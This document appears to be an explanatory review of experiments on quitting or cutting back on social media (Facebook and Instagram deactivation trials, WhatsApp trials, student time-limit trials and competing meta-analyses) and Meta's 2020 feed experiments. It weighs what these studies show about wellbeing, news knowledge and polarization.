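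People who left Facebook or Instagram spent a few more minutes a day on each of Twitter, Snapchat, TikTok, YouTube and web browsers, but no single app replaced either platform. People who left Facebook also spent 4 more minutes a day on Instagram, while people who left Instagram did not detectably increase their use of Facebook.

The better measurement in 2020 probably explains some of the disagreement with 2018, because people are bad at estimating their own phone use. The pandemic may also explain some, since there was less to do offline in fall 2020.

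Substitution helps explain why the effects were small. People who left one platform gave up less than half of their social media use, even before counting any time they moved to other apps. In the tracked control groups, Facebook users spent 51 of their 108 daily minutes of social media on Facebook, and Instagram users spent 25 of their 126 minutes on Instagram.

Because participants switched to other apps, the trials also partly compare one engagement-ranked feed with another. People still felt better, which co-author David Lazer calls "remarkable" in Northeastern University's *Taking a break from Facebook and Instagram can boost emotional well-being*. If all such feeds were equally harmful, switching would do little for mood, and the trials would miss most of the damage. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the gains come mostly from differences between Facebook or Instagram and the apps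 that replaced them. Less screen time can't explain the Instagram gains, because screen time didn't fall.

### Is the effect too small to matter?

In the Reason magazine article *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health*, Nicastro (2025) argues that the 2020 results are trivial. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson told Nicastro that an effect must reach 0.21 SD before researchers can separate it from noise, and 0.41 SD before people might begin to notice it. Ferguson warned that large datasets make many "nonsense relationships" statistically significant, and noted that the survey questions are not clinically validated measures of depression or anxiety.

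The 0.21 SD threshold is hard to defend for a randomized trial large enough to detect 0.06 SD. Ferguson's warning applies better to studies that compare heavy and light users, because these groups differ in many other ways, and a big sample will pick up even slight differences unrelated to social media. Random assignment removes that problem, but people may still give the answers they think the researchers want, and a small bias of that kind could produce a small effect. The control group's week away was partly meant to reduce this risk by making everyone feel they were in a study about leaving.

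Many psychological therapies would also fall short of Ferguson's higher threshold of 0.41 SD. Allcott and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of 419 randomized trials, in which nine types of psychological intervention, including cognitive behavioral therapy and mindfulness, improved wellbeing by 0.16 to 0.42 SD, with an average of 0.27 SD. By this comparison, leaving Facebook was about 22 percent as effective as the average intervention (0.060 ÷ 0.27), and leaving Instagram about 15 percent. The working paper and Northeastern's article swap these two percentages. The 0.09 SD gain in 2018 would be about a third of the average intervention's effect.

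Other comparisons make the effect look smaller. Republicans in the 2020 sample scored 0.48 SD higher on the emotional state index than Democrats with similar demographics, eight times the effect of leaving Facebook. Between 2008 and 2022, a related measure of distress among Americans aged 18 to 24 worsened by 0.37 SD. The effect of leaving Instagram on that age group was about 17 percent as large. A whole generation adopting an app over many years could have a very different effect from one person leaving it for five weeks, so the 17 percent figure does not estimate how much of the decline Instagram caused.

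The two sides are partly answering different questions. An individual who leaves Facebook for a month shouldn't expect to notice much, and Allcott and colleagues themselves call the improvement marginal. For a platform or a government, though, small average effects can add up across many users. Averaged over the three questions and both platforms, the change was equivalent to 3.8 percent of users moving up one answer option, or 38,000 in a million.

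Neither view gives much support to the claim that these platforms make the average adult user seriously unhappy, at least in a way that a few weeks away can reverse. Nicastro is right that viral posts calling the study "shocking" oversold it. But Ferguson's conclusion that it found no reliable evidence of a benefit from cutting back is too strong for Facebook.

### Meta's role in the 2020 trial

Eight of the working paper's 27 authors worked at Meta, which has an interest in the results. An anonymous forum user raises this conflict of interest in *YSK that Stanford scientists recently examined what happens when people stop using*, linking to a Reuters report as evidence that Meta halted internal research on social media and asking whether something "more sinister" than substitution explains the small effects.

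The terms of the collaboration partly address concerns about Meta's involvement. Meta did not pay the independent academics, who had final authority over the analysis plan, the data analysis and the text, and it could not block publication of any result. NORC, a research organization based at the University of Chicago, ran the surveys, and the team filed its final plan the day before the last survey began. The results also went against Meta's interests, since they suggest that people feel better without its products.

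Meta could still have influenced what the team studied. It drew the sample, placed the invitations, switched off the accounts and supplied the data on platform use. The project was mainly about politics and included only three questions on emotional state. A company worried about the findings could benefit from a narrow set of questions without interfering in the analysis.

The 2018 trial is a useful check on the 2020 estimate because it did not rely on Meta's internal data. It found an effect of 0.09 SD, somewhat larger than the 0.060 SD from 2020, but it had only about 1,600 participants and a much wider margin of error, so the two results don't clearly conflict. Allcott and colleagues also compared their results with seven earlier trials of at least a week away from social media, including the 2018 trial, which had an average effect of 0.11 SD when weighted by precision. Even if Meta's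 involvement reduced the 2020 estimate, the earlier trials suggest that the true effect is still fairly small.

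## Paying people to leave social media: effects on knowledge and political attitudes

Most of the experiments that measured how people felt after leaving Facebook also tested their knowledge of the news and measured their attitudes toward political opponents. People who left usually knew less about current events. Their feelings about political opponents changed little in most trials and worsened in one.

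### News and false stories

In the 2018 US trial, Allcott and colleagues found that four weeks without Facebook lowered news knowledge by 0.19 SD. *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting* (Asimovic, Nagler and colleagues, 2021) found a drop of 0.27 SD after one week in Bosnia and Herzegovina. The US drop may have been smaller because the longer break gave people time to find other sources of news. The Bosnian participants who left Facebook also answered "unsure" slightly more often (3.6 of 8 questions, against 3.3 in the control group), so part of the drop reflected uncertainty rather than mistaken belief.

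The 2020 trial measured false beliefs more directly. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) built one knowledge index from three sets of questions, which covered the candidates' policies, recent news events (some of them invented), and true and false claims that had been circulating online. Leaving Facebook hardly changed the overall index (−0.033 SD, 95 percent confidence interval −0.069 to 0.003), but two of its parts moved in opposite directions.

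Among people who left, news knowledge fell by 0.098 SD, a little under a fifth of the gap between college graduates and everyone else. For example, fewer of them knew that Amy Coney Barrett had joined the Supreme Court, or that undercover agents had foiled a plot to kidnap Michigan's governor. Their ability to tell true claims from misinformation rose by 0.042 SD, and they were less likely to believe three false claims, including that millions of fraudulent ballots had been cast.

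The improvement on misinformation was not significant by the team's standard. Its p-value was 0.012, but its Q-value, which adjusts for the number of tests, was 0.132, so the result is suggestive at best.

People did little to replace the news they had lost. Those who left Facebook spent only about one more minute a day on news apps, and they reported getting political information just over one time less per week, from a baseline of about 26. They also reported getting less of it from television and online news outlets, perhaps because Facebook had been bringing them those outlets' stories.

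A French trial, reported in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being and informational treatments do little* (Arceneaux, Foucault and colleagues, 2024), supports this explanation. The researchers recruited 2,246 Facebook users before the 2022 presidential election and offered a random half €80 to leave Facebook until the final vote, about three weeks later. Knowledge of political news fell by 0.07 SD, but knowledge of sports and entertainment did not change. Many people may follow sports on purpose and come across politics only because friends post about it. Leaving had essentially no effect on whether people believed invented headlines.

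The French figure is an intention-to-treat effect, and compliance may have been poor. Only a little over a third of those assigned to leave said they had not checked their feed at all. Some may have misread the question, since the polling firm checked that accounts were switched off, but the effect of actually leaving could be larger than 0.07 SD. The team also sent some of the leavers four messages with advice, such as to cross-check information. Halfway through, this group knew more about politics than the control group, but by the final survey they knew less, as did the other leavers.

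Two projects on the messaging app WhatsApp give the clearest evidence about exposure to false stories. WhatsApp has no ranked feed, and messages spread when people forward them, so these trials test the effects of seeing less misinformation but can't show the effects of engagement optimization.

Ventura, Majumdar and colleagues, in *Misinformation Beyond Traditional Feeds*, studied Brazil's 2022 presidential election. Most people can't easily give up WhatsApp, so the team asked a random group to turn off automatic downloads of images, video and audio for three weeks, and not to open any by hand. New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics reports a sample of more than 700 in its account of the trial, *Does Reducing Exposure to Image and Video Content on Messaging Apps*. After the three weeks, participants looked at four true and four false headlines and reported which they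 had seen before and which they thought were true. Recall of the false headlines fell by 0.38 SD, and recall of the true ones fell by considerably less.

But on average, people did not get better at telling true headlines from false ones. Those who had been receiving political content on WhatsApp several times a day improved, while those who rarely received any got worse. One possible reason is that people who see fewer rumors also see fewer corrections, and losing the corrections may matter more for those who rarely received political content.

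*Deactivation Experiments* (Ventura and Tucker, 2025) describes a larger follow-up in Brazil, India and South Africa, which had similar results. In a four-week trial with 2,220 people during the 2024 elections, some participants avoided media files and others limited WhatsApp to five minutes a day. These participants saw fewer false rumors, less true news and less uncivil political talk, but again their judgments of what was true did not change.

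Leaving social media or cutting back therefore involves a trade-off. People know less about the news, as studies in the US, Bosnia and France have found. They also see less falsehood and hostility, but the evidence that they end up believing fewer false things is much weaker.

### Political activity and votes

The largest political effect in the 2020 trial was on participation. Allcott and colleagues counted how many of six political activities people had done, such as attending a protest, giving money or trying to persuade someone how to vote. Leaving Facebook lowered this count by 0.167 SD and leaving Instagram by 0.090 SD. Most of the drop came from fewer people posting about politics or signing petitions online. Some of that is close to automatic, because people can't post from a deactivated account.

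Turnout hardly changed. The confidence intervals exclude a change of more than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction, and official voting records showed the same result as the survey.

The result for vote choice is less clear. The researchers scored each person 1 for a Trump vote, −1 for a Biden vote and 0 for anything else. Leaving Facebook lowered the average score by 0.026 (confidence interval 0.005 to 0.046), the same change as if 1.3 percent of all participants had switched from Trump to Biden. (The paper applies the 1.3 percent to Trump voters only, but the scoring implies a share of the whole sample.) Among people who voted for one of the two, the effect is 1.16 percentage points of vote share, enough to matter in a close election.

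The p-value was 0.015, but the Q-value was 0.076, just above the team's preregistered threshold of 0.05. The interval excludes zero because it is not adjusted for the other tests.

Two findings give some reason to take the estimate seriously anyway. About 20 percent of the control group reported a different vote from the one they had planned at the start, so some people's votes were open to change. The estimate also stayed below zero under the team's worst-case assumptions about who had dropped out.

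The main reason to doubt the estimated 0.026 fall in the vote score is that leaving Facebook lowered Trump's favorability by only 0.013 SD. In the control group, a 1 SD difference in favorability was associated with a 0.6 difference in the vote score, so the expected fall is about 0.013 × 0.6 = 0.008, less than a third of the estimate. The true effect, if there is one, is probably smaller than estimated.

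Even a real effect on votes would not show that the ranking algorithm favored Trump. Trump's campaign might have used Facebook better than Biden's did, or users might have posted more in Trump's favor.

### Polarization in 2018 and 2020

The 2018 trial is the main experimental evidence that leaving Facebook reduces polarization, and the effect was clearer for opinions on issues than for feelings about the other party. The researchers measured both again in 2020. Their index of issue polarization covered eight opinions, on subjects such as immigration, policing and mask rules, and measured how closely a person's answers matched their own party's positions. The table gives the changes in both outcomes, measured in standard deviations (SD), with 95 percent confidence intervals for 2020.

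| Outcome | Facebook, 2018 | Facebook, 2020 | Instagram, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue polarization | −0.10 (significant) | No significant effect; changes beyond ±0.04 excluded | No significant effect; changes beyond ±0.04 excluded |
| Affective polarization | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.031 (−0.062 to 0.000) | −0.030 (−0.064 to 0.003) |

The two trials' results differ much more on views about issues than on feelings toward the parties. Allcott and colleagues suggest that people hear about politics from many sources during a presidential election, so losing one matters less than it would in a midterm year. The 2020 survey also asked about different issues, and chance could explain part of the difference. The 2018 trial was far smaller, and significant effects found in small trials tend to be overestimates.

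The 2020 average may also combine opposite effects. Leaving Facebook increased issue polarization among strong Democrats and seemed to reduce it among strong Republicans, though the reduction was not significant. This could happen if both groups moved towards the Democratic position, which would take Democrats further from the other party and Republicans closer to it.

The 2020 results on affective polarization suggest a small reduction rather than no effect. Neither platform's estimate is significant after adjustment, but the two are almost identical. Treating the samples as independent and weighting the estimates by their precision gives an average of about −0.03 SD, with an interval of roughly −0.05 to −0.01. This calculation singles out one outcome after the results were known, so it should be given somewhat less weight. Affective polarization in the US has grown by an average of 0.021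 SD a year since 1978, so 0.03 SD is about a year and a half of growth. That is still far too small to suggest that five weeks away from Facebook or Instagram makes the typical person much friendlier to the other party.

Leaving Facebook had even less effect in the French trial, with almost no change in people's feelings about rival parties, people with opposing ideologies, or citizens with North African or other African immigrant backgrounds. The team calculated that the data were about 7 to 17 times as likely if leaving had no effect as under the alternative they tested. The WhatsApp trials didn't find a meaningful change in political attitudes either.

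False claims of fraud spread on social media in 2020, so reduced trust in the election was another plausible harm. Leaving either platform had no significant effect on an index of how free and fair people thought US elections were, and the confidence intervals exclude changes larger than 0.04 SD. But leaving did increase perceived legitimacy among people who used Facebook more than the median participant.

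This result is limited evidence about the "Stop the Steal" movement, which disputed the election outcome, because Meta reactivated the accounts the day after the vote and the trial missed most of that campaign. Republicans who left trusted the election no more than those who stayed, once the researchers adjusted for the date of each response. They had seemed to trust it more because people who left tended to answer the survey earlier, and Republicans' trust was falling by the day.

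### Who people talk to instead

The Bosnian trial is the only one in which attitudes got worse. The war in Bosnia and Herzegovina in the 1990s was fought mainly between ethnic Bosniaks, Serbs and Croats. Asimovic and colleagues ran their trial in July 2019, in the week when the country commemorates the genocide of Bosniaks at Srebrenica and arguments about the war intensify. They expected people who stayed off Facebook that week to feel warmer towards other ethnic groups.

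Instead, among the 353 people who finished, those who had left Facebook showed lower regard for other groups than those who had stayed. They scored 0.24 SD lower, with an interval of about −0.45 to −0.03, on an index that included a feeling thermometer and questions about willingness to cooperate.

The researchers' explanation is that people who left Facebook spent more time with friends and family. In a town where nearly everyone has the same ethnicity, conversations with friends and family would rarely include anyone from another group, and that week they may well have been about the war. Facebook offered some contact with other people's views. The team checked this explanation against census data on the ethnic mix of each person's town. Regard for other groups fell in the more uniform towns and did not change in the more mixed ones.

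The team designed the census test after seeing the main result, so it is weaker evidence than a preregistered test, although three measures of ethnic mix gave the same pattern. Dropout is a bigger concern. Among people the researchers reached by email with their assignment, about 60 percent of those told to leave Facebook finished the study, compared with 75 percent of the control group. The two groups still looked similar on the characteristics the team measured, but people willing to leave that week could differ in other ways.

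*Replicating the Effects of Facebook Deactivation in an Ethnically Polarized Setting* (Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker, 2023) repeated the design in a preregistered trial in Cyprus, which is also ethnically divided. It found no significant overall effect on attitudes to the other group. In the 2021 part of the sample, however, the effect of leaving depended on how mixed people's offline contacts were, as in Bosnia. This partial support makes it plausible that offline contacts matter, but a larger test is needed.

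If it is right, Facebook may have no single effect on polarization, because the result would depend on whether a person's feed is more or less hostile than whatever replaces it. When Arceneaux and colleagues combined the Facebook trials, they estimated that leaving Facebook lowers news knowledge by 0.09 SD and has about zero effect on polarization. But the polarization average mixes attitudes to parties with attitudes to ethnic groups, and decreases in some places with an increase in another, so it doesn't rule out real effects in particular settings.

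### A trial in 23 countries

A much larger trial could help settle how much the effects depend on the setting. In *Testing the Casual Impact of Social Media Reduction Around the Globe*, Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues (2025) plan to have more than 8,000 people in 23 countries cut their social media use for two weeks. They will measure news knowledge, exposure to online hostility, attitudes toward other groups and wellbeing, and examine whether the effects vary with a country's income, inequality and level of democracy. Asking people to use social media less in general, rather than leave one platform, should also make it harder for them to replace one feed with another.

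*Nature* accepted the study in principle based on its methods, before the main data collection, so publication should not depend on whether the results are striking. The team has run pilots with 894 people in three countries but is withholding those results because it wants academics and members of the public to predict what the full trial will find.

The results do not appear to be out yet. Data collection was due to run throughout 2026, and in June CSMaP's *Deactivation Experiment* page still listed the study as a working paper, with only the pilots completed.

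The trial should be much better at estimating a worldwide average than at explaining differences between countries. With 8,000 people in two equal groups, a simple comparison would be accurate to within about 0.04 SD. A single country would have about 350 participants, and its estimate could be off by about 0.2 SD, nearly as much as the effect in Bosnia. Estimates of how the effect varies with national income or democracy would be limited mainly by the number of countries, 23, because each country has only one level of each.

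## Trials of cutting back among young adults and the dispute over pooled results

Many smaller trials ask people to use social media less instead of paying them to switch off an account. Typically, researchers recruit one or two hundred students, give a random half of them a daily time limit for one to three weeks, and ask everyone how they feel. In an influential 2018 trial, the psychologist Melissa Hunt and colleagues limited undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania to 10 minutes a day on each of Facebook, Snapchat and Instagram. These students became less lonely than those who carried on as normal, and those who started out most depressed became less depressed. The groups did not differ on most other measures.

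A time limit is harder to enforce than deactivation. Researchers can check whether an account is still active, while a limit only works if people stop themselves every day. But a limit lets people keep some of what they value, such as news from friends, so it could in principle do more good than leaving.

People in these trials know which group they are in, so they may give the answers they think the researchers want (a demand effect). *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* notes that telling a control group to use social media as usual may not prevent this, so its researchers gave their control group a different activity to take on.

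Substitution is also a problem in these trials. Collis and Eggers (2022), in *Effects of restricting social media usage on wellbeing and performance*, limited half of a group of students to 10 minutes a day across Facebook, Instagram and Snapchat. Those students moved to instant messaging, spent as long on their devices as before, and showed no significant change in wellbeing.

### Four experiments in which most people broke the limit

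The psychologist Andrea Howard and her students at Carleton University tried to replicate Hunt's result in four experiments, for a paper due to appear in *Clinical Psychological Science*. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn't Improve Well-Being* describes the results. The first three experiments had 644 participants, all iPhone users under 30, who sent in screenshots of their phones' usage records. For three weeks, the restricted groups could generally use social media for only 30 minutes a day. Some versions instead limited only the apps participants thought affected them most, or asked them to interact only with people they also knew offline.

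None of these versions meaningfully improved depression, anxiety, loneliness or life satisfaction. But of the 346 people with a time limit who provided later data, only 10 percent stayed under 30 minutes for at least one week. Participants had been using social media for nearly three hours a day before the trial.

In the fourth experiment, with 229 people, the team raised the limit to 60 minutes and sent daily reminders. More than half of the restricted group did not meet the target on any of the 21 days, and only two people met it every day. The group cut its use a little, but not significantly more than the control group. Wellbeing did not differ between the groups.

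When the two groups use social media for about the same time, comparing them reveals little about the effect of using it less. Suppose that keeping to the limit would improve wellbeing by 0.2 SD, but only one person in ten does so and the rest change nothing. The intention-to-treat effect would be 0.02 SD. A simple comparison of 229 people in two equal groups has a margin of error of about 0.26 SD, so it would almost certainly miss an effect that small. Even if everyone kept to the limit, it would detect the 0.2 SD effect only about a third of the time.

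The people who did cut back reported no more improvement than people who used social media as usual. This comparison isn't a reliable test of cutting back, because people who can stick to a limit may have been less attached to the apps, or less unhappy, from the start.

The experiments are much better evidence about the effects of advising people to cut back. Asking young adults to cut back doesn't seem to change their behavior much, let alone their mood, if they aren't especially motivated. Paying people probably helps, since most of those paid to leave in the 2020 deactivation trial stayed away.

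Other trials with similar limits have found benefits. The Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, describes an Iowa State University trial in which students with a 30-minute limit reported better wellbeing and sleep after two weeks than a control group. Davis and Goldfield (2025), in *Limiting Social Media Use Decreases Depression, Anxiety, and Fear of Missing Out*, randomly assigned 220 emotionally distressed young people to limit their use or continue as normal. Dolan (2024) reports in *Experiment finds limiting social media use can reduce mental health issues* that the limit was one hour a day for three weeks and that symptoms of depression and anxiety fell. Distressed people may have more to gain, as Howard suggests, but they may also hope more strongly that the treatment will work.

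### Two studies without a randomized control group

Two recent studies in major medical journals seem to show bigger benefits, but neither assigned people at random.

Calvert, Cipriani and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health*, followed 373 Americans aged 18 to 24 for two weeks and then offered them a week-long "detox" from five platforms. The 295 who accepted cut their use from 1.9 hours a day to 0.5, although about two thirds still opened Instagram. Their depressive symptoms fell by 24.8 percent, anxiety by 16.1 percent and insomnia by 14.5 percent, but loneliness did not change.

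The 24.8 percent is an average of each person's own percentage change, and those changes varied enormously (an SD of 79 percentage points). On the depression questionnaire, the average score fell from 5.95 to 3.90, or 0.44 SD. (The paper's text gives 0.37, but its table lists that figure for insomnia, and the scores support the table.)

A drop of 0.44 SD is about seven times the improvement from leaving Facebook in the 2020 trial. But Calvert and colleagues compared people with themselves a week earlier, so the drop includes the effects of anything else that changed and any demand effect. They acknowledge both problems. Participants also rated their mood and anxiety every day, and those ratings did not improve significantly.

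The people with the worst symptoms improved most, which Calvert and colleagues interpret as a sign that they benefit most from the detox. The same pattern would appear if the detox did nothing. People who score very badly once are often having an unusually bad week and tend to score better the next time, an effect called regression to the mean. *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* describes a trial that shows why a control group matters. People who gave up Instagram for a week became less depressed and gained self-esteem, but a control group that kept using it improved by a similar amount.

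In Powers Health's *One week less on social media linked to better mental health* (2025), Christopher Ferguson, the critic of the Facebook trials, argues that participants in the detox study probably changed their answers to match what the researchers expected. Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association calls such breaks "a simple and free solution that seems to lead to quick improvement". The study can't rule out that such demand effects explain the whole drop, though Ferguson can't show that they do.

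The second study, published in *JAMA Pediatrics* in November 2026, was observational. According to Psychiatric News' *Reduced Social Media Use Improves Well-Being in High-Risk Young Adults* (2026), Dae-Hee Han and colleagues used survey data on 2,358 people aged 18 to 24 who visited social media several times a day and reported all four of depression, anxiety, distress and sleep problems. A year later, some had cut back to once a day or less. After two years, 57 percent of them no longer had all four problems, compared with 49 percent of those who kept up their frequent use.

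This study covers a much longer period than any of the trials of time limits, and the researchers adjusted for differences such as substance use. But people may have cut back because they were already feeling better. Also, 49 percent of the people who didn't cut back improved by this measure, so some of the improvement in the detox study may have happened without the detox.

### Why the pooled averages differ

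A meta-analysis averages the results of many trials, giving more weight to the more precise ones. At least five meta-analyses since 2024 have pooled experiments on using social media less, and they reached different conclusions partly because they pooled different things.

Ferguson's meta-analysis came first and covered 27 experiments. The average effect was close to zero, a result that Haidt and Rausch (2026) dispute in *Social media is harming adolescents*, a chapter of the World Happiness Report. Thrul, Devkota and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed Ferguson's data in *Social Media Reduction or Abstinence Interventions Are Providing Mental Health Benefits*, after removing seven studies in which participants had not been asked to cut back or abstain.

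*The effects of social media restriction* (Burnell, Meter and colleagues, 2025) included randomized trials of either limits or complete breaks, with any measure of subjective wellbeing. *The effects of social media abstinence on affective well-being and life satisfaction* (Lemahieu, Vander Zwalmen and colleagues, 2025) covered only complete breaks. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* (May, Malouff and Meynadier, 2025) covered only depression. The newest paper, *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health*, came out in June 2026 and reports several outcomes separately.

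| Meta-analysis | Trials included | Average effect in SD (positive means better), with 95% interval where given |
|---|---|---|
| Ferguson | 27 experiments, not all of them on cutting back | 0.088 (−0.018 to 0.197) |
| Thrul and colleagues | Ferguson's set without seven studies | Under a week: −0.175. A week or longer: 0.156 |
| Burnell and colleagues | 32 reports, 5,544 people | 0.17 (0.08 to 0.27) |
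| Lemahieu and colleagues | 10 studies, 4,674 people | Nothing significant for good mood, bad mood or life satisfaction |
| May and colleagues | 10 trials, 1,491 people | Depression: 0.25 (0.10 to 0.41), adjusted for publication bias |
| *Effect of Social Media Constraints on Mental Health* | 35 studies, 7,160 people | Depression: 0.22 (0.12 to 0.32). Anxiety: 0.19 (0.05 to 0.34). Wellbeing: 0.36 (0.10 to 0.63) |

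The estimates differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. Ferguson's interval includes Burnell's average of 0.17 SD, so the results are compatible, even though only one of the intervals includes zero.

Trial length might matter, but the evidence is mixed. Thrul and colleagues found that very short breaks made people feel worse and longer ones made them feel better, with the best results at around three weeks. The 2026 meta-analysis also found larger effects on depression in longer trials. But length made no consistent difference in Burnell's data and no significant difference in May's, and one trial found no benefit even after four weeks without social media. Comparing trials of different lengths also gives weaker evidence than the randomized trials themselves, because longer trials may differ from shorter ones in other ways.

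The choice of outcome seems to explain less of the disagreement than one might expect. Lemahieu's null results are for mood and life satisfaction, while the clearest gains elsewhere are in depression, so cutting back could relieve symptoms without making people happier. But Burnell and colleagues found almost the same effect on positive measures (0.17 SD) as on negative ones (0.18 SD), and the largest average effect in the 2026 analysis is for wellbeing. Lemahieu's focus on complete breaks may matter more. In May's data, limiting use had about twice the effect of stopping completely, but with only ten trials the difference was not significant.

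The trials' results also varied a lot around these averages. The I² statistic, the share of this variation that chance is unlikely to explain, was 47 percent in May's analysis and above 75 percent for several outcomes in the 2026 one. An average of 0.2 SD may therefore combine trials in which cutting back helped considerably with others in which it did nothing.

All of these averages depend on the quality of the trials, because pooling can't remove a bias that most of them share. *The Impact of Social Media Use Interventions on Mental Well-Being*, an earlier review, rated 22 of its 23 studies as low quality, largely because of how they selected participants and because participants knew which treatment they were getting.

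The trials are also small. Burnell's reports average about 173 people each, while the 2020 deactivation project had more than 35,000 and found effects of 0.04 to 0.06 SD. Small trials can exaggerate an effect if researchers are more likely to publish the successful ones. May and colleagues found little sign of this, but tests for it are weak with only ten trials. The difference in effect size could also be real, since the small trials studied younger people and often restricted several platforms at once.

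### Haidt and Rausch's reading, and their critics

In a chapter they wrote together, Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist at New York University, and his colleague Zachary Rausch argue that social media is unsafe for adolescents. Haidt makes the same case in his 2024 book, *The Anxious Generation*. They describe themselves as making the case for the prosecution, and the chapter uses seven kinds of evidence, including surveys, internal company documents and trials of cutting back.

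Their main complaint about null results is "blending", or averaging together trials, outcomes and people that they think should be kept separate. They argue that short breaks cause something like withdrawal, so mixing them with longer ones hides the benefit. They count 16 experiments with a clear measure of depression and report that symptoms fell in 14. They also cite Project Mercury, a trial that Meta ran in 2020 with the research company Nielsen. According to Meta's summary, people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta called those findings "tainted" by existing media coverage of the company, in effect claiming that demand effects had biased them.

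Part of this dispute is about facts that anyone can check. In a series of posts that began with After Babel's *The Fundamental Flaws of The Only Meta-Analysis of Social Media Reduction Experiments*, Rausch and Haidt alleged that Ferguson had included the wrong studies and recorded some effect sizes and sample sizes incorrectly. Shores of Academia's *Fundamental Flaws in Meta-Analytical Review of Social Media Experiments* makes a similar case. The critics seem to be right about study selection, at least, because a study can't show the effects of cutting back if its participants were never asked to do so.

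Their own first reanalysis also had problems. *A Statistical Interrogation of "The Case for Causality, Part 1"* (Jané, 2024) examined its statistical approach, and After Babel acknowledges criticism that the reanalysis took simple averages instead of weighting trials by size. For example, if a trial of 2,000 people finds 0.09 SD and a trial of 60 finds 0.60 SD, the simple average is 0.35 SD, but the average weighted by size is 0.10 SD. The later meta-analyses avoid this mistake and still find a benefit, so the case no longer depends on that reanalysis.

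The evidence for withdrawal is weaker. Thrul's results are consistent with it, but a drop in mood after a day or two offline could also come from boredom or from missing friends. In the week-long experiment in *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects*, people who stayed away did not report the stronger desire to use social media that one might expect in withdrawal.

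Haidt and Rausch also make some choices that favor their side. They quote Burnell's effects with problematic studies removed, which are 0.28 SD for anxiety and 0.19 SD for depression. They say in a note that when all the studies are included, the effect for anxiety falls to 0.17 and the effect for depression rises to 0.22. So the claim that the effect is especially large for anxiety depends on excluding those studies.

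Researchers also disagree about what counts as a large effect. Burnell and colleagues describe the average effect in their meta-analysis as small and see "only weak support" for restricting social media. Haidt and Rausch use the same meta-analysis to argue that two weeks of cutting back could reduce clinical depression among young adults by about a third.

The calculation uses a wellbeing questionnaire on which people score about 51 on average, with an SD of about 7. A score below 41 suggests probable depression. A small shift in the average can greatly change the number of people below that cutoff. If scores follow a bell curve, about 7.7 percent of people fall below 41. If everyone's score then rose by 0.22 SD, or 1.5 points, about 5.0 percent would score that low, roughly a third fewer.

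That arithmetic is correct, and it shows how an effect too small for one person to notice can still matter. Even an improvement of 0.06 SD, as in the 2020 Facebook trial, would reduce the share below 41 by about a tenth. But the calculation assumes that everyone gains equally, including people near the cutoff, and that none of the 0.22 SD comes from demand effects. It also treats a low score on a wellbeing questionnaire as a diagnosis. The 2026 meta-analysis estimates that a short-term worldwide reduction in use would prevent 17.5 percent of cases of depressive symptoms, a smaller but still substantial benefit.

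The biggest gap in Haidt and Rausch's argument is the participants' age. They write that the trials confirm a benefit for adolescents (roughly ages 10 to 19), but all of Burnell's trials involved college students or adults, with an average age of 23. ScienceBlog reports that none of the 40 randomized experiments in a 2026 review included anyone under 16. Haidt and Rausch expect larger effects in younger people because the brain is especially adaptable during puberty, and they argue that trials on individuals miss harms to whole groups of friends. These trials don't test either claim, though either could be true.

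Some evidence on teenagers now exists, but it comes from interviews. In the UK government's *Social media restriction pilots* (2026), 13- to 17-year-olds who tried restrictions described better sleep, mood and concentration. The benefits seemed more likely to last when the restriction was a shared norm rather than imposed on them alone.

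## Feed changes on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election

In fall 2020, Meta changed the feeds of tens of thousands of volunteers on Facebook and Instagram in four experiments it designed with outside academics. Unlike trials of quitting or cutting back, these experiments didn't require users to change their own habits. Some users got a chronological feed. Others stopped seeing reshared posts, saw fewer posts from politically like-minded sources, or saw no political ads. All four changes clearly altered what people saw, but none had a detectable effect on political polarization.

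### Who ran the experiments

The experiments were part of the same project as the 2020 deactivation trials. Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side and chose 15 colleagues (Iyer, 2023, *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*). The founders of Social Science One, which arranges research partnerships with companies, had recommended Stroud and Tucker to Meta, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*.

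Meta placed survey invitations in people's feeds from August 31 to September 12. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) report in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* that Meta invited 14.6 million Facebook users, of whom about 988,000 clicked, 194,000 agreed to take part and 75,000 finished the first survey. On Instagram, 4.6 million invitations led to about 48,000 completed surveys. The team then randomly assigned people to a control group or to one of the changes.

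The volunteers were unusual. Those in the like-minded experiment used Facebook more than most users do, and about half had a college degree. Only one in 200 people invited to take the survey finished it. The researchers weighted the results so that the sample resembled Facebook users in general. Weights can correct for traits such as party and education, but not for whatever led those people to respond.

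Participants agreed that Meta might change their feeds, but nobody told them which change they would get. This reduces demand effects (participants responding as they think researchers expect), which are a problem in trials where people cut back on social media. The team also had a rule, inspired by clinical trials, for stopping any change that affected participants' welfare much more than expected.

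The academics had the same control over analysis and publication as in the deactivation trials, and again took no pay from Meta for the work. Meta paid for recruitment and data collection. Six of the academics list research grants from Meta in the disclosures for the working paper version of *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*.

The academics did not get the raw data on individual users. Meta wrote the code that turned those data into a form the team could analyze, and the academics reviewed and approved the code. Michael Wagner, a University of Wisconsin–Madison professor whose job was to observe the project, spent more than 500 hours in its meetings. Wagner told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that the academics could watch on a shared screen while Meta's researchers ran the analyses. The academics would have had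 to become temporary employees of Meta to handle the data themselves, and they wanted to avoid that tie.

This arrangement would make it hard to hide a mistake in the planned analysis, but the academics depended on Meta to tell them what else the data could show. One team asked for data on who follows whom, and Meta's researchers said no. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team in the project was using some network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

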